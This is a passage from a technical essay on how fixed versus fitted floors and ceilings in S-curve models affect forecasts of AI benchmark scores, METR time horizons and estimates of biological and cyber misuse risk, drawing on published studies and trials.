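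Measuring the lapse rate as precisely as possible would waste trials, because nobody needs that number for its own sake. In 2013, Prins proposed a compromise called the psi-marginal method. After each answer, it updates the probabilities of all combinations of threshold, slope and lapse rate. It then chooses the next stimulus to reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope alone. It still presents some very strong stimuli, but only when learning about lapses is the best way to improve the other two estimates. It can also be set to target only the threshold, which makes the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less precise.

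Evaluators could apply the same principle to harm by choosing the experiment that would most narrow the interval for x*, rather than the one that would best measure the ceiling. In the four-anchor example, that experiment is clearly the 200 easy questions.

Researchers can also share a lapse rate across several experiments with the same person, since lapses by definition don't depend on the stimulus. Or they can use a hierarchical model, which gives each person their own lapse rate but uses everyone's data to estimate it. For an AI model, sharing a rate across benchmarks makes sense for crashes and formatting failures if the benchmarks use the same software, but not for faulty answer keys, because the proportion of items that Land and Bikel's method flagged varied widely between tests.

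### Four parameters on language models

The problem is harder in test theory, which fits a separate curve to every question, so each curve has only as many data points as there are examinees. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* found that the correlation measuring how well the fit recovered the questions' slopes rose from 0.47 with 100 examinees to 0.73 with 500. With only 25 or 50 examinees, the fits were particularly likely to fail to converge. Studies of language models rarely have even 200 examinees.

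Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, tested 12 models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Eight were strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and the other four were deliberately weak. The researchers built a neural network, PSN-IRT, that estimates each model's ability and each question's slope, midpoint, floor and ceiling. They compared it with four conventional methods, training on 60% of the answers and testing on 20%.

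The table gives the percentage of held-out answers that each method predicted correctly. The one-parameter curve has only a midpoint, and the later columns add the slope, floor and ceiling in turn.

| Method | 1 parameter | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 72.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| Variational inference | 72.1 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
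| VIBO (a faster variational method) | 70.1 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| PSN-IRT | 79.5 | 75.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that no consistent pattern emerges as the number of parameters grows. The four-parameter version of their own network did best, but it beat the one-parameter version by only half a percentage point. Under each conventional method, a curve with one or two parameters did at least as well as the four-parameter curve. The fitting method mattered far more than whether the asymptotes were fixed or free.

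This is weak evidence for fixing the asymptotes. The test measures how well each curve predicts held-out answers from the same 12 models that supplied the training answers, not how accurately it estimates a crossing. Two curves can predict those answers equally well and still disagree about a stronger model, as the Palamedes example shows. The comparison does show that a good predictive score is no reason to trust a fitted ceiling.

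For their analysis of the benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues trained the network on all the answers. Averaging each benchmark's item parameters gave these floors and ceilings, which they call guessing rates and feasibility:

| Benchmark | Format | Mean fitted floor | Mean fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | Multiple choice | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.89 |
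| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| BBH | Mixed | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | Written answer | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| MATH | Written answer | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| TheoremQA | Written answer | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Written answer | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| HumanEval | Code | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | Code | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Some of these values look reasonable. On MMLU, a four-option test, the fitted floor of 0.24 is very close to the chance rate of 0.25. But GPQA Diamond also has four options, and its fitted floor is only 0.15. The fitted floor for GSM8K is also 0.15, even though its mathematics problems require written answers, which a model can hardly ever guess. Many GSM8K problems are easy enough that even weak models solve some of them, so the fitted floor may reflect those correct solutions rather than guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusually high guessing rates could also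 arise because the models had seen the questions in training.

The fitted ceiling for GPQA Diamond implies that even a perfect model would score only 64%, but Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 94.5%. Zhou and colleagues interpret low feasibility mainly as a sign of vague or flawed questions. On this test, though, most of the gap between 64% and 100% must have come from questions that were too hard for the 12 models.

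The fitted values show how hard questions were mistaken for faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3's estimated ability was well above 3, while item midpoints rarely exceeded 1. When a model's ability is that far above an item's midpoint, only a low ceiling can explain a wrong answer. A curve with the average GPQA parameters (a slope of 0.86, a midpoint of 0.19, a floor of 0.15 and a ceiling of 0.64) has a height of 0.60 at an ability of 3. So does a curve with the same slope and floor but a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint of 2.85. Results from models with abilities near 3 therefore can't show which curve is right, and a much stronger model is needed.

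If an evaluator in 2025 had used the fitted ceiling to forecast when models would reach 80% on GPQA Diamond, they would have predicted that models never would. A ceiling fixed at 1 would have been much closer to the truth, even though it makes no allowance for faulty questions.

Zhou and colleagues checked that their estimates were stable by refitting the network to random subsets of the items and comparing the results with the full fit. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.88 for the floors and 0.90 to 0.94 for the ceilings. But the same 12 models answered every subset, so each item kept the same pattern of right and wrong answers, and a hard question that looked faulty in the full fit would look faulty again. Testing the ceilings would require new, stronger models.

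### What pooled item-level data can add

Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items, or more than 167,000 in total. If all 12 models answered every item, the data included about 502,000 right-or-wrong answers, which is 12 for each item and only three for each parameter. More items would not help, because each one adds four parameters of its own.

Pooling helps when the items share parameters. If 10,000 four-option questions have one common floor, weak models' answers to all of them contribute to a single estimate. The questions' midpoints can still differ, which helps because the same model then meets some questions far below its ability and others far above it. Its answers therefore contain information about both ends of the curve. The easy questions serve as free trials, and the hard ones show what models score when they have to guess. Land and Bikel relied on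 shared values in this way when they fixed both asymptotes to build their ability scale. They then freed the asymptotes item by item.

However, a shared value is an average, and pooling reduces only its random error. A fit can misclassify items that are too hard for strong models as items with faulty answer keys. If this happens across thousands of items, the average will be precise but wrong, as GPQA's ceiling of 0.64 was. To distinguish hard items from those with faulty keys, an evaluator needs a stronger model or a person who checks the answer.

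The larger limitation is that pooled answers describe only the score curve. They can help place a new model more precisely on the capability scale and narrow the estimates of the benchmark's floor and ceiling, but they don't show how many novices would complete a laboratory task with that model's help. Even with a perfect capability scale, three to five human trials would give only three to five points on the harm curve, and its four parameters would be just as hard to separate.

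## How the choice has moved published AI estimates

The best-documented case of asymptotes changing a published AI estimate comes from METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR refitted its data with eleven alternative methods to see how much the horizons changed.

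### METR's time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test suite to 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. For each model, METR fits the curve

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is a four-parameter logistic with the floor fixed at 0 and the ceiling at 1. The horizontal axis shows how easy the task is (−ln t) instead of how capable the model is. The horizon for any success rate p is h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). The shallower the slope, the further apart the 50% and 80% horizons are.

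With a ceiling of 1, the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. A steep curve would give these failures (the lapses discussed earlier) almost zero probability, so the fitted curve is shallower, as the perception simulations would predict.

METR tested the size of this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured at the time, by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

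Those figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. On a one-second task, the original curve gives a failure rate of roughly 1 in 600, while the steeper one gives less than 1 in 10,000. The curves cross at a task length between five and six hours, where both give a success rate of just over 60%. The steeper curve is higher on shorter tasks, which lengthens the 80% horizon, and lower on longer tasks, which shortens the 50% horizon.

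Lowering the ceiling has the same effect as removing the easy failures. Suppose a model passes 98% of one-minute tasks and 62% of tasks that take 5 hours and 20 minutes. These rates are close to the original curve for Opus 4.6. The curve in each row of the table goes exactly through both points.

| Ceiling | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 12.2 hours | 70 minutes |
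| 0.995 | 0.64 | 11.6 hours | 77 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 10.8 hours | 87 minutes |
| 0.985 | 0.82 | 9.8 hours | 103 minutes |

Lowering the ceiling by 1.5 points shortens the 50% horizon by a fifth and lengthens the 80% horizon by nearly half. The 80% horizon changes this much, even though it lies between the two known points, because the task lengths at those points differ by a factor of 320.

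One of METR's eleven alternatives had a ceiling of 0.995, which assumes that a model fails at least 0.5% of attempts, however easy the task. METR took the value from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, but says it did not consider the exact figure carefully. The percentages METR published for a later adjustment imply that this variant gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 11.2 hours, compared with 12 hours for the original curve, and an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes, compared with 70 minutes. The effect is much smaller than that of removing the easy failures, probably because Opus 4.6 fails more than 0.5% of easy attempts.

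METR fixed the value at 0.995 rather than estimating it. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the time horizon, METR explained that it has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. It also warned that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

According to the same note, if 2% of the tasks were broken, scores could level off at 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The threshold would be above the ceiling, so the curve would never cross it. A reader who saw only the zero might conclude that the models were useless at tasks of any length. METR thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

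METR's fitting program had also flattened the curves by mistake. It penalised steep slopes, a common way to stabilise estimates, until METR corrected this in March 2026. The penalty raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A slope penalty therefore distorts the estimate in the same direction as a ceiling that is too high, and a shallow fitted slope could result from either.

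### Other curves and other tasks

Across all the methods, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Some methods used curves that approach their limits more slowly than the logistic, so they allow for more failures on easy tasks. Others minimised squared errors, which gives less weight than maximum likelihood to a failure to which the curve assigns almost no probability. A few, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assumed no formula. Most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, but generally left them within the published confidence intervals.

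METR tested which curve predicts best by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. A logistic with the same slope for every model predicted best. The curves with ceilings of 1 and 0.995 did about equally well, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. Like the held-out answers in Zhou and colleagues' study, the test is limited because curves that match on the available data can diverge beyond them.

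Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks labeled as easy may therefore be harder than their labels suggest, and lowering the ceiling would be the wrong way to correct for failures on them.

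To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted horizons are calculated from the published percentage changes, except for the 12.0-hour figure, which METR reports directly.

| Curve | 50% horizon | After adjustment | 80% horizon | After adjustment |
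|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 1 | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, ceiling 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull (a survival curve) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The longest 50% horizon is 1.4 times the shortest before the adjustment and less than 1.2 times the shortest afterwards. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from how they respond to mislabelled tasks. However, METR warns against relying on these numbers. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

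METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. According to METR, just five of those 31 have measured human times. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. This 40% drop is larger than the drop from removing every easy failure.

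The difference comes almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, so the scores may well be legitimate, but a handful of tasks still changed the estimate by nearly five hours. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique of the earlier suite, also complains of too few tasks. It counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for models in 2025.

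METR calculates its published confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts and refitting the same form of curve, so the intervals allow for the choice of tasks but not the choice of curve. More tasks will narrow the intervals without removing the bias from a wrong ceiling. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old suite, and METR reports that it is 2.3 times with the new one. Longer tasks would also help, by directly testing whether models succeed half the time at the estimated horizon. The need for them is becoming urgent, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

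The time horizon is a capability crossing. It estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% on a particular collection of tasks, and no anchor study links a 12-hour horizon to a level of harm. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen. It also points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

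If a company adopted a time horizon as a danger threshold, the required success rate would determine whether a ceiling error made safeguards start too early or too late. For a model like Opus 4.6, a ceiling that is too high lengthens the 50% horizon, which could trigger safeguards too early, but shortens the 80% horizon, which could trigger them too late.

### What other published fits assume

Other researchers have fitted S-curves to benchmark scores, with different variables on the horizontal axis. The earliest examples here date from 2024 and cover models that are now obsolete, so they are useful mainly for their methods.

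Owen (2024) predicted benchmark scores from the scale of a model's training. Kearns (2025) describes that method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and proposes a replacement, which he applied to 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) condensed the results of standard benchmarks into a few general measures of capability in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, then used those measures to predict performance on harder tasks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the scores of AI agents by predicting Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers, from release dates, and then predicting scores from those ratings.

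Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best models score for a given amount of training compute by fitting the score that only 2% of models should exceed. Krakauer fitted the record score on each benchmark against time.

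| Fit | Horizontal axis | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, as Kearns describes it | Scale of training | Chance rate plus a fitted offset | Always 1 above the floor |
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Fixed at the chance rate | Fixed at 1 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Capability from other benchmarks | Fixed at 0, on normalised scores | Fixed at 1, on normalised scores |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Elo rating | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 1, or 1.67 for RE-Bench |
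| Ho and colleagues | Estimated capability | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 1 |
| METR | Task length | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at 1 (0.995 in one variant) |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Training compute | Estimated, at least 0 | Estimated, at most 1 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Estimated | Estimated, with no limit at 100% |

As Kearns writes it, Owen's curve has a floor and ceiling that are always 1 apart, so the fitted offset moves both together. On a two-option test, setting the floor at the chance rate of 0.50 puts the ceiling at 1.50. The curve is then steepest at a score of 1, the highest possible on a real test, so it would reach high thresholds too early. An offset that lowers the ceiling to 1 also lowers the floor to 0.

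Kearns avoids this problem by using the three-parameter model from test theory, with the floor at the chance rate and the logarithm of the AI model's parameter count as x. His tests need separate floors because their questions have between 2 and 19 options, so chance rates range from 0.50 down to 0.05. To fit the curve with standard software, he transforms each score using ln[(s − c)/(1 − s)], which also appears in the crossing formula. The transformation is undefined for scores at or below chance, and about half of all random guessers score there. Eight of the 19 tests have only two options, so an analyst who uses this transformation needs a rule for such scores.

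Ho and colleagues acknowledge that guessing can raise a benchmark's floor and that errors can lower its ceiling, but they fixed the limits at 0 and 1 because they wanted the simplest method. They set the zero of their scale using WinoGrande, a language test on which each question has two options. According to their curve, a model with a capability of zero should score 50% on it, which is also the score expected from random guessing. With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1, the curve's midpoint would be 75%.

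The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between models, but the assumed floor does. Assuming too low a floor makes multiple-choice tests appear to separate weak and strong models less sharply than they do. In the earlier two-anchor example, lowering the floor from 0.25 to 0 reduced the slope from 0.98 to 0.61.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops abruptly at 0 and 1. It fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. The two shapes can still reach a given score at different points. If both have the same midpoint and the same steepness there, the line reaches a score of 0.95 at 1.8/a units above the midpoint and the S-curve at 2.9/a, where a is the benchmark's slope parameter. When a is 1, the difference is about two years at the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, 0.55 units a year. Refitting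 both shapes to the same scores would probably narrow the gap, but a good overall fit is still weak evidence about the top of the curve.

A default ceiling of 1 can be a mistake, as it would have been for RE-Bench, where scores can exceed 1. Pimpale and colleagues instead used a ceiling of 1.67, the average of the benchmark developers' estimates of the best achievable result on each task. They wanted to forecast when agents would reach a score of 1, and a curve with a ceiling of 1 would never reach that score.

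The forecast of when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified left the ceiling at 1. A ceiling of 0.90, the lower end of Brand and Denain's range, would have ruled out scores above 90%, which Claude Mythos Preview later achieved.

### One ceiling overtaken, another impossible

A ceiling estimated from the data can turn out to be too low. Three models have since passed the 92% ceiling that Krakauer fitted for GPQA Diamond, and models had already passed the 64% ceiling that Zhou and colleagues fitted for the same test.

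Nothing in the original fit indicated that the GPQA Diamond ceiling would be wrong within months. Krakauer chose between an S-curve and a straight line using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. For GPQA Diamond, the S-curve scored 16.7 and the line 29.6, a very large difference. For MMLU, the scores were almost even, at 25.9 and 27.0. The GPQA ceiling therefore had far stronger statistical support than the MMLU ceiling.

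The criterion is unreliable with so little data. The GPQA fit used eight points, and statisticians recommend a correction for small samples that adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k the number of estimated quantities. If the scatter around the curve is counted as one of these quantities, k is 5 for the S-curve and 3 for the line. The correction adds 30 to the S-curve's value and 6 to the line's, which raises them to 46.7 and 35.6 and reverses the ranking. The straight line is no better as a forecast, since it eventually passes 100%, but eight points were too few to estimate a ceiling.

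The 104% ceiling for HumanEval has the opposite fault, since no model can score more than 100%. It comes from a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that slows down more gradually than it speeds up. Krakauer reasonably interprets the value as a sign that scores had not yet levelled off. But a forecast from this curve would give a date for a score of 102%, and its date for any high threshold would be too early if the true ceiling is 100% or less.

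An upper limit on the ceiling would have prevented only one of these errors. The bounds that Zhang, Jin and colleagues used would have excluded a ceiling of 104% but allowed one of 92%.

### Testing the forecasts on later models

Several researchers have backtested their curves by fitting them to older or weaker models and comparing the predictions with the results of newer or stronger ones. None of the backtests below compares crossing dates under fixed and estimated asymptotes, so they are only indirect evidence about the choice.

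Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These tests support the S-shape, but the models they covered are now several generations old.

Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted their curves to the earlier groups and predicted the leading scores in the next one on six benchmarks. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they used a general capability measure to predict scores, and 9.5 points when they used Elo ratings. They chose Elo ratings for their forecasts because the data were public.

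On a curve that runs from 0 to 1, a range of 9.5 points on either side of 0.50 covers about 0.8/a units of capability, while the same range around 0.90 covers 3.9/a. A method can therefore predict scores fairly well and still give a very uncertain date for reaching 90%.

For January 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for the best agents. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. A ceiling below 1 would have lowered the forecast, but slower progress than expected would also explain the shortfall. The choice of supporting software changed the forecast by 33 points, while the forecast for the best agents was off by 6.1 points.

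By contrast, Ho and colleagues' forecasts would have underestimated progress over the latest year in their data. They also suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, where most models score close to zero, on the flat part of the curve.

The most extensive backtest is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who estimated both asymptotes. They fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, and did this three times. The share of new models below the curve differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve. However, they tested the curves only within the range of compute the earlier models covered. This is a sensible way to check whether a curve remains valid over time, but it does not test extrapolation, where the fitted ceiling matters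 most.

On four of the six benchmarks, the curves stayed accurate to within about two points. On MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult competition problems, newer models beat the predicted limit more often than expected. A separate analysis that accounted for release date estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 3% on this test at the start of the study period and 94% at the end.

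On a curve of scores against compute, the ceiling therefore depends on training methods as well as the benchmark. A ceiling fitted to early models partly reflects how well developers could train models at the time, so better methods can raise it even if the questions stay the same.

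## The floor and ceiling of harm itself

The floor of the harm curve is the harm people cause without AI. The ceiling may be low because attackers lack practical skill or materials, because defences are good, or because few people are willing to attack. Researchers can't work out either limit from a benchmark's questions and answer key, so they have to run trials, search records of past attacks or ask experts.

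Let h₀ denote the success rate without AI. It equals the curve's floor, cₕ, only if a useless model leaves people no worse off than having no model. A weak model might mislead its users, and their success rate would then fall below h₀ before rising with capability. The four-parameter logistic cannot fit that dip, just as it cannot fit benchmark scores that dip below chance.

### Added risk and extra risk

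Toxicologists compare the effect of a dose with the background rate in two ways, and we can use both for AI. Added risk is the difference, h − h₀. If 1,000 people attempt a task, an added risk of 0.10 means 100 more successes, whatever the value of h₀. Extra risk is (h − h₀)/(1 − h₀), which divides that difference by the share of people who would have failed without AI. If AI never turns a success into a failure, extra risk is the share of those failures that it turns into successes. This is the same formula as the correction for guessing, with h₀ in place of the chance rate.

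The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives the success rates for the trial's five tasks and for the core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production together). Some of the rates are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Added risk | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
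| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.042 | 0.19 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.136 | 0.30 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | −0.028 | −0.03 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.063 | 0.07 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −0.014 | −0.01 |

Micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) and RNA quantification have nearly the same added risk, about four percentage points. But AI looks much more useful for RNA quantification when measured by the ratio, and much more useful for micropipetting when measured by extra risk. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but the two measures would still rank the tasks in opposite orders if the rates were exact.

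The choice between added and extra risk also changes the success rate at which a threshold is crossed. With a floor of 6.6%, a threshold of 0.10 corresponds to a success rate of 16.6% for added risk and 15.9% for extra risk, a trivial difference. With the cell-culture floor of 55.3%, the two rates are 65.3% and 59.7%. If success at cell culture levels off at 86%, the crossing formula gives an extra-risk crossing about 1.0/a units of capability below the added-risk crossing.

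Extra risk also has an implicit ceiling of 1. If the true ceiling is 1, the curve crosses an extra-risk threshold of E at b + (1/a)·ln[E/(1 − E)]. This formula doesn't include the floor, so the threshold is relative and has the faults described earlier. If the true ceiling is lower, the calculation still includes people whom no AI could help among those an AI might have helped.

Added risk suits decisions about harm better because it counts the additional successes. In work described by Murray and colleagues, Righetti and Halstead use it to estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza rose by ten percentage points.

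### What the laboratory trial measured

The floor of the core sequence is 6.6% (five successes among 76 people), with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 14.5%. A threshold of five times the floor could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 72%. A threshold of ten percentage points above the floor has a much narrower range, from 13% to 24%. Narrowing the confidence interval to two percentage points either side of 6.6% would take about 590 people in the control group alone.

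Expert judgment overestimated the floor. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12.0% of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 27.0% with it. For molecular cloning, the assumptions used to plan the trial put success without AI at 58.5%, more than three times the actual rate. Multiplying the predicted 12.0% by five would have set the threshold at 60%, instead of the 33% that the observed floor implies.

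People in a control group may also use AI. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using it occasionally during the study. If the AI helps, such use raises the measured floor and lowers the measured uplift. Excluding those four people did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

The trial was large enough to exclude big effects. The interval for added risk on the core sequence runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points, and the upper limit of the ratio is 2.62, so with mid-2025 models and eight weeks of work, these novices had crossed neither a ten-point threshold nor a five-fold one. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Given the low success rate in the control group, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

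Finding the ceiling would require a much stronger model, but the trial suggests that dropout might be one of the factors that set it. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, and by subtraction only four of those 25 completed the cell-culture task. If all the other 128 had completed it, the success rate would have been 132/153, or 86%. Dropout works like a lapse rate, since even perfect advice does not help someone who has stopped coming to the laboratory. People with a strong motive might persist longer than paid volunteers, so dropout might lower the ceiling less outside the trial.

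Other obstacles depended on the AI. In the cloning task, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A better model could remove this obstacle, so the obstacle belongs to the rising part of the curve rather than its ceiling.

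Demonstration may be harder to replace. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. If so, the ceiling depends on how the AI communicates as well as on the information it provides, and an AI that could correct the user's hand movements from live video would have a higher ceiling than a text chatbot.

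People with AI finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. A longer trial might have turned some of that progress into completed tasks. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Someone working alone would have to arrange all of this, which could lower both the floor and the ceiling.

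Most earlier hands-on studies were too small to reveal either limit. Hong and colleagues describe these studies, including a 2025 pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, as having ten or fewer participants, a short duration or both. If none of the five people in a group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). A pilot of that size can expose practical problems in a study's design, but it barely constrains a harm curve.

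### The same generation of models on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI used models from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some, Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

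Capability was therefore about the same in the two studies, but uplift was large in one and undetectable in the other, so a single harm curve for "biology" cannot pass through both results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which gives an added risk of 0.226 and an extra risk of 0.24. Using these figures to estimate risk in laboratory work would put the crossing far too early.

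The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so part of the limit was how people used the AI. In the laboratory trial, too, some people hardly used the models, while one used 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

Ignoring the AI lowers the ceiling in a predictable way. Suppose that a share v of people ignore it and succeed at the rate h₀, while the others could reach a ceiling of D. The ceiling for the whole group is

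dₕ = v·h₀ + (1 − v)·D

With v = 0.2, h₀ = 0.066 and D = 0.60, the ceiling is 0.49. If everyone learned to use the AI, it would rise to 0.60 with no change in any benchmark score. A curve fitted to trials from 2025 could therefore understate later harm even if its capability scale were perfect. However, people can use AI more without using it well. In the laboratory trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

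The sample in Zhang and colleagues' study also has two sizes, the number of people and the number of questions. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each switching between working with AI and without it. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation in ability, but asking the same ten people more questions would not show how a different ten would perform.

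### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers cannot run a trial in which participants attack real companies, so estimates of harm from hacking rely more on judgment. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), several of them at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack. They range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each one, expected annual damage is a product:

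damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the attack succeeds 8.1% of the time. Perfecting the first two steps raises this only to 10%. The third step sets the ceiling until AI can help with it, after which a small further gain in capability might cause a large rise in harm.

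Of the four factors, only the chance of success has a ceiling of 1. If AI multiplied each factor by 1.5, total damage would grow about fivefold, but a trial that measured only the success rate would find a much smaller effect. Extra risk also can't be calculated for annual damage, because annual damage has no maximum to take the place of the 1 in 1 − h₀.

The floor is the level of harm when attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the model. Murray and colleagues estimated it from incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years, and an expert reviewed each estimate. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks, so the data on success rates are poor. Some of the data may also include attacks that used AI, although models were much weaker then. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o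 solved 12.5% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition problems.

For new kinds of attack, the floor may be zero. If amateurs never attack nuclear plants today, no multiple of the current rate describes what would happen if AI made such attacks possible. The added risk is still well defined, but someone has to estimate the number of attackers without a past rate to start from.

To estimate harm above the floor, the team held a two-round study with nine cybersecurity experts on one scenario, ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. The experts considered five increasingly hard tasks from Cybench and five from BountyBench, a collection of real software vulnerabilities that people were paid for reporting. For each task, they estimated the relevant factors, assuming attackers had an AI that could do that task and all easier ones. They gave a best guess, a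 range and their confidence in the range, then discussed their reasons and revised the numbers.

With ten factors, each expert had to supply 50 such estimates. To reduce the work, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. Raising one such step to 100% would multiply overall success by at most 1.18, although raising three of them could multiply it by as much as 1.63.

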